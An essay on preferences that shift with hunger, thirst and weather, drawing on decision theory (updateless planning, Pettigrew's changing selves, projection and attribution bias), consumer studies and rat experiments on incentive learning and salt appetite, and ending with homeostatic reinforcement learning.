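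*Geometric UDT* calls wants like these "nosy neighbors". It considers a machine that must learn what people want while following Updateless Decision Theory, which was designed to prevent conflicts between a person's desires at different times. An agent that follows this theory acts on the plan that looked best before it had observed anything. Suppose the machine thinks people are equally likely to want rainbows or puppies. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies. If people care only about the world they are in, the best plan is to find out what they want and provide it, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows is worth only 50.

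Now suppose people care just as much about what the machine would have done if they had wanted the other thing. Always making rainbows then counts twice for people who want rainbows, so its expected value is 0.5 × 200 = 100. Finding out what they want is still worth 95. The machine therefore makes rainbows even if it observes that people want puppies.

Ann's case shows why this conflicts with the consistency condition. Suppose that Ann, whether hungry or full at noon, cares as much about what she would have done in the other state as about what she does. At breakfast, she then values a meal in either state at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 and a walk at 2, so she plans to eat even if she is full. But if she is full at noon, she prefers to walk. So sensible wants after each observation don't make a planner consistent unless they also ignore what she would have done after other observations, or agree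 about it.

Some wants seem nosy but aren't. Suppose a reliable adviser tells someone that cows have feelings, and she decides that eating them would have been wrong even if he had told her the opposite. She thinks the cows would still have had feelings and the adviser would have been mistaken, so she isn't imposing her present wants on a person who wanted something else. We can describe her with fixed wants and changing evidence, as in description C.

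A reader of *Geometric UDT* objects that the machine is right to make rainbows, since people who care equally about both worlds might as well have whichever is easier to produce. The author replies that this depends on what the 50% means. If people's wants are half for rainbows and half for puppies, the reader is correct. If people have one true want and the machine doesn't yet know which, ignoring the evidence would be an avoidable disaster if that want is for puppies. The post proposes treating the two possible wants as parties to a bargain. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get from a machine that acted on its observations, and the machine then looks for a plan that is better for both.

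### Averaging over past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) addresses conflicts between the wants that a person really has at different times. One of his characters, Aneri, must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, so conservation, which allows some self-direction, suits her better now than police work, which allows very little. But she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and that she would then be slightly more satisfied as a police officer than she would be in conservation.

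He summarizes his solution in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He treats a person as a group of selves and lets the present self decide for them all. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves give it. Future selves deserve some weight because they live with the results, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices for her. The present self may count for a little more than the others.

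For the woman with the crisps, salad is worth 4 at both times. If her hungry self has weight w and her breakfast self has weight 1 − w, crisps are worth 3 × (1 − w) + 6 × w = 3 + 3w. She should therefore plan to eat the crisps if w is more than one third, and the salad if it is less. If she uses the same weights at noon, she will keep to the plan.

Giving extra weight to the present self can bring the conflict back. Suppose she always gives three quarters of the weight to her present self. At breakfast crisps are worth 3.75, so she plans the salad. At noon her hungry self gets that weight, so crisps are worth 5.25 and she eats them. If the present self's share is only 60%, crisps are worth 4.2 at breakfast and 4.8 at noon, and she both plans and eats them. In this example, the conflict returns only when the present self's share is above two thirds.

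A deeper objection is that we can average her values only if they are on a common scale, and her choices don't determine one. She would make the same choices at each time if we halved all her hungry values. Crisps would then be worth 3 to her hungry self and salad 2, and she should plan the crisps only if her hungry self had more than half the weight, instead of more than a third. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare utilities between selves. Strotz thought this was the same difficulty as comparing utilities between different people, and he likened a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns managing an estate.

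Even with a common scale, Pettigrew leaves the weights largely open and accepts that different weights can be reasonable. This seems right for a decision about whether to have children. But the woman can't use his theory to choose what to eat until she has decided how much her hunger should count, and her view on that was different at breakfast and at noon.

### Is it irrational to break a plan?

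The usual argument that it is irrational for preferences to depend on observations resembles the money pump. Suppose the woman holds a voucher for crisps, valid if she is hungry. At breakfast she pays a small fee to exchange it for a salad voucher. At noon, when she is hungry, she pays another fee to change it back, so she has paid twice and holds the voucher she started with. Selden and Wei count exposure to such losses among the problems that changing tastes can cause.

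But the dealer can exploit her this way only if she is naive. If she knows she will reverse the exchange, she can refuse the first trade. The soup example is better evidence for the value of consistency, because she makes no mistake at either time and still gets something she always ranks below the salad. She would be better off by both rankings if she could stick to her plan. This gives her a reason to learn to stick to it, but it doesn't show that eating the crisps is irrational once she is hungry and wants them more.

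Sticking to an old plan can also be strange. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost all interest in it and now wants to study physics. When friends invite her to join their band, she would hardly be more rational if she accepted for the sake of consistency. His novelist Cheragh can't make her preferences agree over time whatever she chooses. If she writes her book, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. Her standards will stay the same if she doesn't write it, and she will then wish she had.

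Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences at different times conflict, as long as he takes the conflict into account. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* likewise denies that a person's separate choices must always add up to the best overall plan. If her preferences at different times conflict, she is like two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. We don't usually call a prisoner irrational for wanting something different from what the other wants.

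It seems most plausible, then, that consistency is required of someone whose wants haven't changed. If C's eater breaks her plan because she misjudged the evidence, she has made an error that she could recognize by the standards she had at breakfast. If a person's wants do change, she isn't rationally required to want at noon what she wanted at breakfast. She is required to anticipate the change as well as she can, and the conflict is often worth preventing.

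It also doesn't tell her which of the two rankings to trust more. Strotz would let people commit themselves to choices that are still some way off, because he distrusts choices that put immediate pleasure ahead of later harm. This favours the salad if she ranked the crisps lower at breakfast because of her blood pressure, which is no better at noon. But people who aren't hungry often misjudge what they will want when they are. If she planned the salad only because she was full of porridge and couldn't imagine wanting crisps, her hungry ranking is better informed.

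## People choosing while hungry, thirsty or cold

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen ran the experiment in *Predicting Hunger* partly to find out whether people who are full can't imagine wanting crisps, or can imagine it but disapprove. They offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, which included banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either a healthy one (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy one (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts). When the experimenters returned, they let people take any snack they liked, without mentioning the earlier choice.

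Some people made the first choice just after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The experimenters also told each person which of these times the snack would arrive. This made four groups of 50. We worked out the last column below from the paper's figures for how many people changed their minds.

| Hungry at first choice? | Hungry on delivery? | Unhealthy snack, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy snack, chosen on delivery |
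|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 92% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 88% |
| Yes | No | 42% | 82% |
| No | No | 26% | 70% |

People took into account how hungry they expected to be when the snack arrived. Of those who were full when they first chose, 56% picked an unhealthy snack for an afternoon when they expected to be hungry, but only 26% picked one for just after lunch. So people who are full seem to treat crisps when hungry and crisps when full as different things, as in description B. But present hunger also affected the choice, though it would have passed by the time the snack arrived. It raised the share of people choosing an unhealthy snack by 22 percentage points when they expected to be hungry on delivery and by 16 points when they expected to be full. A fixed ranking combined with accurate forecasts would not produce these increases.

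Some of the 22 points might come from new information. A worker who is hungry at half past four learns how hungry she gets at that hour, which helps her choose if her snack will arrive at the same hour next week. She learns much less about how she will feel after lunch, so information is a poor explanation of the 16 points, unless she plans to save the chocolate for later. A more basic problem is that the experimenters used the time of day to vary hunger. People are probably also more tired in the late afternoon, and tiredness may explain part of the difference.

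When the snacks were delivered, far more people chose unhealthy ones than had done so in advance. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. The shift toward unhealthy snacks was larger among women than among men. Misjudged hunger can't be the main reason for it, because even among people who were full on both occasions, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to 70%.

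Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. In their example, a healthy and an unhealthy option would arrive at the same time. The healthy one yields 25 units of utility in the period when it arrives and 200 in the next, while the unhealthy one yields 100 in each. Suppose any utility that isn't immediate counts for half. When the options arrive, the healthy one is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. One period earlier, all the utility is still in the future, so the healthy one is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. The person therefore plans to have the healthy option but then takes the unhealthy one.

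On this explanation, her wants change between the two choices because the snack arrives, not because of hunger. Read and van Leeuwen compare her to a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. He knows how strong his craving is, since he has it now, but he demands self-control only from his future self. This is plausible, though a person can know how hungry she will be and still not foresee that she will give in when someone holds out a Mars bar.

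The earlier choice still had some influence. Among people who were full when the snacks arrived, 82% took an unhealthy snack if they had been hungry a week before, compared with 70% if they had been full. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people started from what they had planned and that hunger made them more likely to abandon a plan to eat fruit. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

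### Projecting present hunger onto the future

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, treat the effect of present hunger as a forecasting error. They argue that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much, and so expect their future wants to be closer to their present ones than they will be. They call this projection bias.

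Let u(c,s) be the true value of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hungry or full. A person who is now in state s′ predicts this value as

(1 − α) × u(c,s) + α × u(c,s′).

If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

Suppose Ann, the eater with description B's values, is hungry and must choose now between a meal and a walk for a time when she knows she will be full. The meal will be worth 1 to her then, but it would be worth 5 now. With α = 0.5, she predicts that its value will be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. A walk is worth 2 in both states, so she chooses the meal and later wishes she hadn't. She makes this mistake whenever α is above 0.25.

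With her values, she would need a stronger bias to make the opposite mistake of missing a meal she will want. If she is full and orders for a time when she will be hungry, she again predicts a value of 3 for the meal and correctly orders it. She would wrongly order the walk only if α were above 0.75.

When α is 1, a person with description B's values makes the same bookings as someone under description A who always plans with her present ranking. But the first person has projection bias and wrongly predicts what she will want, while the second may predict her hunger perfectly and not care. We can't tell from the snack experiment which kind of person took part, because participants didn't have to say what they expected to want.

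Paying people for accurate predictions helps show whether their wrong predictions are real errors. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. Each side was then rewarded for correctly guessing the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both guesses lie between the two true prices, with an α of about 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for buyers. Nobody could gain by imposing her own taste on the other side, so these look like real errors. They concern other people's prices, but in a related experiment, people who predicted their own selling price before they received a mug also guessed too low.

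We can make a similar rough calculation for the snacks if we treat percentages of people as utilities. Suppose, as Loewenstein and colleagues propose, that the true share of people who want an unhealthy snack is 78% when they are hungry and 26% when they are full. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full picked an unhealthy snack 42% of the time, which gives an α of 0.31. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry picked one 56% of the time, which gives an α of 0.42. With an α of 0.31, Ann would value the unwanted meal at 2.24 and still order it.

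This depends on using the advance choices as the standard. On delivery, 90% of the hungry people took an unhealthy snack, compared with 76% of the full ones, a difference of 14 points. But a week earlier, people had chosen as if future hunger would make a difference of 30 points or more. If the choices on delivery show what people truly want, they had overestimated the effect of future hunger, which is the opposite of projection bias. The gap between the two effects is statistically significant in Read and van Leeuwen's own analysis. Perhaps chocolate is so tempting on delivery that hunger makes little further difference. Still, the effect of present hunger on the advance choices is better evidence for projection bias, because it doesn't depend on which standard we use.

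Because of the problem of scale, we can't tell from a mistaken order alone whether it came from a strong bias or from strong wants when hungry. Beth, for example, makes the same choices as Ann at noon, but a meal and a walk are worth 20 and 8 to her when she is hungry. If she orders while hungry for a time when she will be full, she wrongly orders the meal with any α above 1/13 (about 0.08). The mug experiment avoids this problem by measuring everything in dollars, provided that a dollar is worth the same to owners and buyers.

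In the model, a person foresees that she will be full but misjudges how being full will change her tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues remark that it would make little difference if she instead misjudged how full she would be. That is right if we only want to predict her orders, but the two mistakes call for different help. Reminding her that she will just have had lunch could correct a mistake about how full she will be. It wouldn't help if she misjudges her tastes, because she already knows about the lunch.

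Loewenstein and colleagues mostly assume that people don't notice their bias, but they mention shoppers who avoid going to the supermarket hungry. These shoppers understand the bias in general but expect it to affect them anyway if they shop hungry.

### Supermarkets and a retraction

Loewenstein and colleagues cite a late-1960s study of supermarket shoppers by Richard Nisbett and David Kanouse as evidence that hungry people buy too much. McArthur and Burstein (1975), in *Field dependent eating and perception as a function of weight and sex*, cite the same research as evidence that obese people respond less than others to internal cues such as an empty stomach. If both claims are right, an average over all shoppers could hide a large effect of hunger on some and little or no effect on others.

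Even a large effect of hunger on purchases wouldn't show that hungry shoppers make mistakes. A woman who buys a pie because she is hungry may eat it on the way home, which satisfies a present want and involves no prediction. Or her hunger may remind her that the fridge is empty. She has projected her hunger only if she buys the pie for Thursday because she can't imagine being full then.

Researchers can't separate these cases using receipts unless they also ask what shoppers planned to buy. *Relationships of consumer characteristics and food deprivation to food purchasing behavior* (1996) describes a study in which researchers recruited 198 people outside a large supermarket and recorded how hungry they were and how long ago they had eaten. On the way out, the shoppers handed over itemized receipts and identified everything they hadn't meant to buy. This separates planned purchases from unplanned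 ones, but a shopper could still have bought an unplanned pie to eat on the way home. We would also need to know what the shoppers later threw away or wished they hadn't bought.

A more recent study, by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University, can no longer be used as evidence. It reported in 2013 that hungry shoppers choose more high-calorie food. According to Medical Xpress' *Short-term food deprivation appears linked to high-calorie food options* (2013), Tal and Wansink asked 68 paid participants not to eat for five hours, then gave some of them crackers to relieve their hunger. They also tracked the purchases of 82 shoppers at different times of day. MinnPost (2013) reported that the late-afternoon shoppers bought an average of 2.48 low-calorie items, compared with 3.96 for those who came after lunch.

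In September 2018, the journals of the JAMA Network retracted this article and five others by Wansink. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in the post *News Release from the JAMA Network*, Cornell could not vouch for the results because it did not have the original data. The list in Reason (2018) includes a second article about hunger, from 2012, which claimed that people who have fasted for 18 hours go for starches first and vegetables last.

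The retraction removes the study's support for the claim that hungry shoppers buy foods with more calories but not more food, as Associated Press' *Food research articles retracted by leading medical journal* (2018) summarizes it. It doesn't affect the much older snack experiment or projection-bias model. As an article in The Conversation argues, a retraction doesn't make a finding false. Hungry shoppers may well choose higher-calorie foods, but we should be no more confident of this than if Tal and Wansink had never published the study. The comparison of shoppers would have been weak even with sound data, because people who shop after work may be more likely than people who shop after lunch to be buying dinner for a family.

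### Hunger and the willingness to wait

Hunger may also change how long people will wait for a reward. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which people either fasted for ten hours or ate within two hours of the test. The researchers measured their blood glucose, asked how hungry they felt and offered them 35 choices between some chocolate bars now and more later, with delays from an hour to a year. Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach* reports that people would normally wait 35 days for a reward to double, but only 3 days when they were hungry.

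For chocolate, description B explains this easily. A bar is worth more to a hungry person, and she is hungry now but may not be next month. Suppose a bar is worth 5 to her when she is hungry and 1 when she is full, and she will be hungry half the time in future. If she predicts accurately, she compares 5 now with an average of 3 later, so hunger makes her impatient. If she has complete projection bias, she expects to be just as keen on chocolate next month, so she compares 5 with 5 and loses this reason for impatience. If hungry people do become impatient for this reason, they must be allowing for some change in their tastes, as the office workers did.

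The researchers also found that hungry people were less patient about rewards that would do nothing for their hunger. The value of food can't explain this as easily. Hunger may change people's attitude to waiting in general, which would be an observation-dependent preference unless the description of every reward includes how hungry the person is when she chooses it. Or hungry people may think less carefully but want the same things as before. Asking them after a meal whether they stand by their choices wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they would disown those choices in either case.

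### Coats, convertibles and cinema tickets

Purchase records cover far more people than experiments do. They don't show how hungry the customers were, but they include the date and often the address, from which researchers can look up the weather. Cold can influence a shopper much as hunger does, because someone who is shivering may overestimate how often she will want a warm coat.

Loewenstein and colleagues work this out for goods that last. Suppose a coat will be useful for 100 days and is worth 2 on a cold day and 0 on a warm one, or 1 a day on average. Its total value is 100 and it costs 120, in the same units, so it isn't worth buying. But on a cold day, a shopper with α = 0.5 values each future day at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so the coat seems to be worth 150 and she buys it. On a warm day, it would seem to be worth only 50.

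According to the model, if shoppers had only one chance to buy, the bias would make them miss good purchases as often as it led them into bad ones. But someone who passes up a coat on a warm day can buy it on the next cold one, while undoing a purchase is usually harder. So biased shoppers buy too much. When they can send goods back, they should return some of their mistaken purchases. If the coat arrives on a day of average weather, it seems worth 100, and the shopper returns it unless that would cost her more than 20.

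Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this pattern in orders of cold-weather items. They estimate that the probability of a return rises by 3.95% when the day of the order is 30°F (about 17°C) colder. This is a small effect. If customers normally returned 150 of every 1,000 items, for example, a proportional rise of that size would mean about 6 more returns.

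The returns make this stronger evidence of projection bias than a rise in orders alone would be. If customers ordered coats because a cold day suggested a cold winter, those coats should be at least as useful as others, and we wouldn't expect more of them to be returned. Wanting a coat more on a cold day isn't enough to explain the order either, because the customer can't wear it until it arrives. Projection bias explains both the order and the return. But cold weather might also attract hurried customers who order the wrong size. And a customer who returns a coat may be projecting the mild weather on the day it arrives, so the return isn't unbiased evidence that the order was a mistake.

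Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, used data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive cars depended on the weather at the time of purchase. A buyer learns little from a warm weekend about the weather over the years they will own the car, but they may learn something about the car, because they can't find out in the rain what driving with the roof down is like. Or good weather may affect only the timing of the purchase, if someone who had already decided on a convertible waits for a sunny day to choose one.

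The Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day* reports that people who bought convertibles in warm spells traded them in sooner. Neither explanation fits easily with this finding, which comes from the same study. It suggests that at least some of the buyers regretted the purchase, but it doesn't show why. Busse and colleagues consider salience as well as projection bias. A buyer might know exactly how much she would enjoy the car in every kind of weather but not think about January because the sun was shining. In Dietrich and List's terms, "open to the sky" was a salient property of the car, while "cold in winter" was not.

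Buchheim and Kolaska studied a simpler purchase, advance tickets for an outdoor cinema. Each ticket is valid for one screening, so only the weather that evening should matter, but orders also depended on the weather at the time of purchase. Buyers can consult a forecast and already know what sitting outdoors is like, so new information is a less likely explanation than it is for cars. Buchheim and Kolaska distinguish two errors that could both contribute. Buyers may be wrong about the weather, expecting the sunshine to last, or wrong about their own tastes, expecting to enjoy a film in the drizzle more than they will. Offering buyers insurance against rain might separate these errors, because a buyer who is sure of sunshine would pay little for it.

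### Crediting the drink for the thirst

People can also be wrong about why they enjoyed something in the past. If Ann first tries a canteen when she is very hungry, she may conclude that the cooking is excellent. Economists call this attribution bias, because she attributes to the food some of the pleasure that came from her hunger.

Suppose a meal there is worth 5 to her, 4 because she is hungry and 1 because of the cooking. If she attributes only half of the 4 to hunger, she thinks the meal would be worth 5 − 2 = 3 without hunger. The next time she is full, she prefers the meal to a walk worth 2, orders it and gets 1. She made the same wrong prediction with a projection bias of 0.5, but that prediction depended on how hungry she was when she ordered. With attribution bias, it depends on how hungry she was when she last ate there, so she can make the mistake even if she is full both when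 she orders and when she eats.

To tell the two apart, we have to vary the earlier state and keep the later states the same. Kareem Haggag and colleagues did this in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* (2019) by randomly varying how thirsty people were before they tasted a new drink, then later asking them about having it again. They also studied whether visitors to an amusement park were more likely to return if the weather had been pleasant on their last visit. In both cases, they found evidence that people confuse a temporary state with the lasting quality of what they consumed.

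The drink experiment is easier to interpret than the park visits because people were randomly assigned to the thirsty and unthirsty groups. Both groups tasted the same drink, so neither had better information about its flavour. The thirsty group did learn how well it quenches thirst, which would be a good reason to choose it again when thirsty, but not after plenty of water. Visitors to the park may have better reasons for their choices. Someone who went in the rain may have found half the rides closed, or may reasonably conclude that it often rains there.

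A real change of taste is harder to rule out. A person who first has a drink when she is parched may come to like it, as the woman in Cadilhac and colleagues' example came to like turmeric after one good soup. She would then choose the drink again and enjoy it, whereas someone with attribution bias would choose it again and be disappointed. The best test is whether her liking fades after she has had the drink a few times without being thirsty, which would show that she had misread her first experience.

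Her memory might not help her correct the mistake. Read and van Leeuwen cite research in which people reconstructed their past attitudes partly from their present ones and partly from theories about how people change, such as the theory that everyone becomes more conservative with age. They don't test this for hunger, but if memories of appetite work the same way, a person who is full now may remember being less hungry at the canteen than she was, and give the cook even more credit.

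## Experiments on hungry animals and models of bodily need

Haggag and colleagues could control how thirsty people were when they tasted a new drink, but not what they had drunk before. With laboratory rats, researchers can control both. They can give a rat a food it has never eaten, decide whether it is hungry or full each time it eats that food, and later change its hunger without letting it taste the food again. This helps show whether an animal wants something because its body needs it, because of what it senses, or because of what it has learned from eating.

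### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

Psychologists call the standard method outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food worth less to the rat, perhaps by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after a meal. When the rat returns, the lever no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn from a mouthful that it no longer likes the food. If it presses less from the start, it must be relying on what it expects the lever to produce and what that is now worth to it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats this as the test of whether a goal controls the animal's behaviour.

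In 1992, the psychologist Bernard Balleine found that whether a full rat presses less for food depends on what it has eaten before, as Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) recount in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. After training, he gave free access to food to half of the rats with this experience and half of those without it, and kept the rest hungry. He then tested them all on a lever that delivered nothing. The full rats that had eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry pressed less, while the other full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones.

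He found the same pattern in the other direction. According to the review *Animal emotion*, rats that learned to press when they weren't hungry did not press more when he made them hungry, unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. Balleine and his colleagues call this process incentive learning, because the animal has to learn from experience what a food is worth to it in each state.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Half the rats had already tasted the drink when thirsty, and the other half had tasted it when not thirsty. The last column compares each group's presses in the test, when no drink arrived, with its presses in the last training session.

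| Early tasting | Test | Presses compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The last group pressed reliably less than the other three. With only eight rats in each group, the differences among those three could be due to chance, even the surprising 107%. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to training, than the thirsty ones (71% and 77%, against 96% and 85%). So the drink was worth less to the rats that weren't thirsty, but only those that had tasted it in that state pressed less before it came back.

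In another experiment, rats pressed a lever for one drink and pulled a chain for another. Each rat had tasted one drink when thirsty and the other when not. When the rats were tested without being thirsty, they cut back on the action that had produced the drink they had tasted when not thirsty. This makes it unlikely that the early tasting had just made some rats less active.

In these experiments the rats' needs changed, and presumably their feelings did too, but their lever pressing changed only if they had learned what the food or drink was worth in the new state. We can describe such a rat with a table like description B's, in which the rat fills in each entry by eating. If it has never eaten the pellets when full, it uses the value it learned when hungry. This resembles complete projection bias, except that the rat relies on a past state instead of its present one.

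The rat's present state is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. Two equally full rats can press the same lever at different rates because only one of them has eaten the pellets when full. In Haskell's terms, we can't merge their histories, even though both rats end up full.

Even rats that have learned about the food may stop acting on what they know. *motivational control after extended instrumental training* confirms that rats can also learn the pellets' lower value by eating them between training and the test, but the size of the effect depends on how much the rats have trained. As *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* explains, a rat that has pressed a lever many times may go on pressing from habit, without thinking of the food. Its presses are then poor evidence of what it wants.

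### A cue for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, got what looks like the opposite result with rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then, whatever the rat did, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into its mouth. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

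After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them more excitable. Later that day, the rats responded to the salt itself with signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, about 40 times as often as before.

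The rats had only ever found the solution disgusting, so they can't have learned from experience that it would taste good in their new state. After their sodium returned to normal, they were less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again. This is weaker evidence, because they had free access to salt for the five days in between and may have learned from it as their appetite faded.

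The experiment doesn't show whether the rats were responding to a need for salt or to a feeling, since the injections presumably affected both. The rats may also have expected pleasure, since over 80% of them made the same tongue movements at the lever before any salt arrived. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how food tastes better to a hungry animal, and seawater tastes better to one that lacks sodium. This effect, called alliesthesia, makes need and pleasure hard to separate.

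An older experiment better separates tasting water from meeting the body's need for it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and provided a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group pecked the yellow key until they were no longer thirsty. The second group never took up pecking it, although the water would have met the same need. But in a further test that delivered water by both routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, however much of it they had tasted.

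So the animals sought water only when they could taste it, but stopped when their bodies had received enough. If their basic wants were about water in the body, as the eater's wants in description C are about energy, we would expect them to use the yellow key whether or not they could taste the water. Perhaps the relief came too slowly for them to connect it with the key.

### Do the two results conflict?

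Balleine's rats had to learn how a new bodily state changed the value of food, while Robinson and Berridge's rats responded correctly at once. This might be because salt differs from ordinary food. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes salt as the only food known to act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. Running short of salt is dangerous, so rats may well have an inborn response to it.

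But this can't be the whole explanation, because Balleine found both patterns with the same food. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* recounts that his rats had to press the lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Rats that had eaten the food only when hungry went on pressing when full, but they rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained when full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. So a change in hunger affected flap opening straight away, but not lever pressing.

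The post suggests that the difference depends partly on how close the action is to the reward. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the solution arrived as it withdrew. In Balleine's experiment, the rat had to complete several more steps before it could eat. A 1995 follow-up study found that experience in the new state mattered slightly for actions that led almost immediately to food, and more for earlier actions.

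Anthony Dickinson, who worked with Balleine, had a similar experience with watermelon. He ate it for the first time on holiday, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and walked back to the watermelon stall, but lost his appetite when he saw the slices. *Preference vs Aversion* concludes from such cases that hunger, thirst and disgust are separate from preferences and affect them only indirectly. On this view, Dickinson walked to the stall because he still had a preference for watermelon, and felt the disgust that stopped him only when he saw the slices.

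Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found some evidence from the brain that two processes are involved (*Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*). A drug that blocks dopamine stopped a food cue from making rats work harder, but incentive learning did not depend on dopamine in the same way.

Rats that find dilute sugar water attractive as soon as they are thirsty may instead be treating it like plain water, which they have often drunk when thirsty. Likewise, the rats in the salt experiment might have been slightly short of salt before and generalized from their ordinary feed. The post mentions this possibility but describes it as less likely than an inborn response.

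The two results don't conflict if hunger can change one action at once and another only after learning, but they make it harder to say what a full rat prefers. Its behavior at the lever suggests that it wants food, while its behavior at the flap suggests that it doesn't. Descriptions A and B both give a full rat a single ranking of eating and not eating, and neither possible ranking would explain both actions.

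### Reward as a return to a target

Keramati and Gutkin's theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, gives a rule for how much a food is worth in each state of the body. "Homeostatic" refers to the way a body keeps things such as temperature and energy close to a target. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. Researchers usually take the rewards as given, but Keramati and Gutkin calculate them from the animal's needs.

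Let D(h) be the distance between the animal's present energy h and its target. If a meal adds k units of energy, its reward is the fall in that distance:

r(h,k) = D(h) − D(h + k).

Suppose the target energy is 100 and a meal adds 20. At an energy of 60, the meal reduces the distance from the target from 40 to 20, so its reward is 20. At 95, the meal takes the animal to 115 and increases the distance from 5 to 15, so its reward is −10. A snack that adds 4 has a reward of 4 at either energy level.

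| Energy | Meal | Snack | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 89 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 95 | −10 | 4 | 0 |

The rule is the same in every row, but the animal's preferences change. At 60, it prefers the meal to the snack and the snack to nothing. At 89 it prefers the snack to the meal, and at 95 it prefers nothing to the meal.

With this measure of distance, the meal is worth 20 at any energy up to 80, so a starving animal values it no more than a fairly hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general measure that gives more weight to large shortages. For example, if we square the distance, the meal is worth 40² − 20² = 1,200 at an energy of 60 and 60² − 40² = 2,000 at an energy of 40.

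Their measure can also combine several needs. Suppose we add the fourth powers of the distances for energy and water and take the square root, which gives the squared distance when only one need is unmet. If the animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the meal is worth about 610 instead of 1,200. A description of this animal's preferences would therefore have to include its thirst, even if it is choosing only between foods.

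Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes its total reward also keeps its total distance from the target as small as possible, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If D₀ is the present distance and the sums continue indefinitely, then

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by making the later distances small. If γ were 1, only the starting and final distances would matter. Going from 60 to 20 and then to 80 would earn −40 + 60 = 20, the same as going straight to 80. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns −40 + 0.9 × 60 = 14, so the direct route is better.

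An animal that follows this rule should also prepare for needs it doesn't have yet. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals got the same signal every day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their temperature. Over eight days, the alcohol lowered it less and less. On the ninth day, the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to prepare for the drop.

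### Does one rule mean one preference?

The theory shows that an animal's ranking of foods can change while its basic aim stays the same. This counts against the argument that a change in appetite must involve a change in basic wants. But anyone who prefers description A can treat each row of the table as a separate ranking and predict the same choices.

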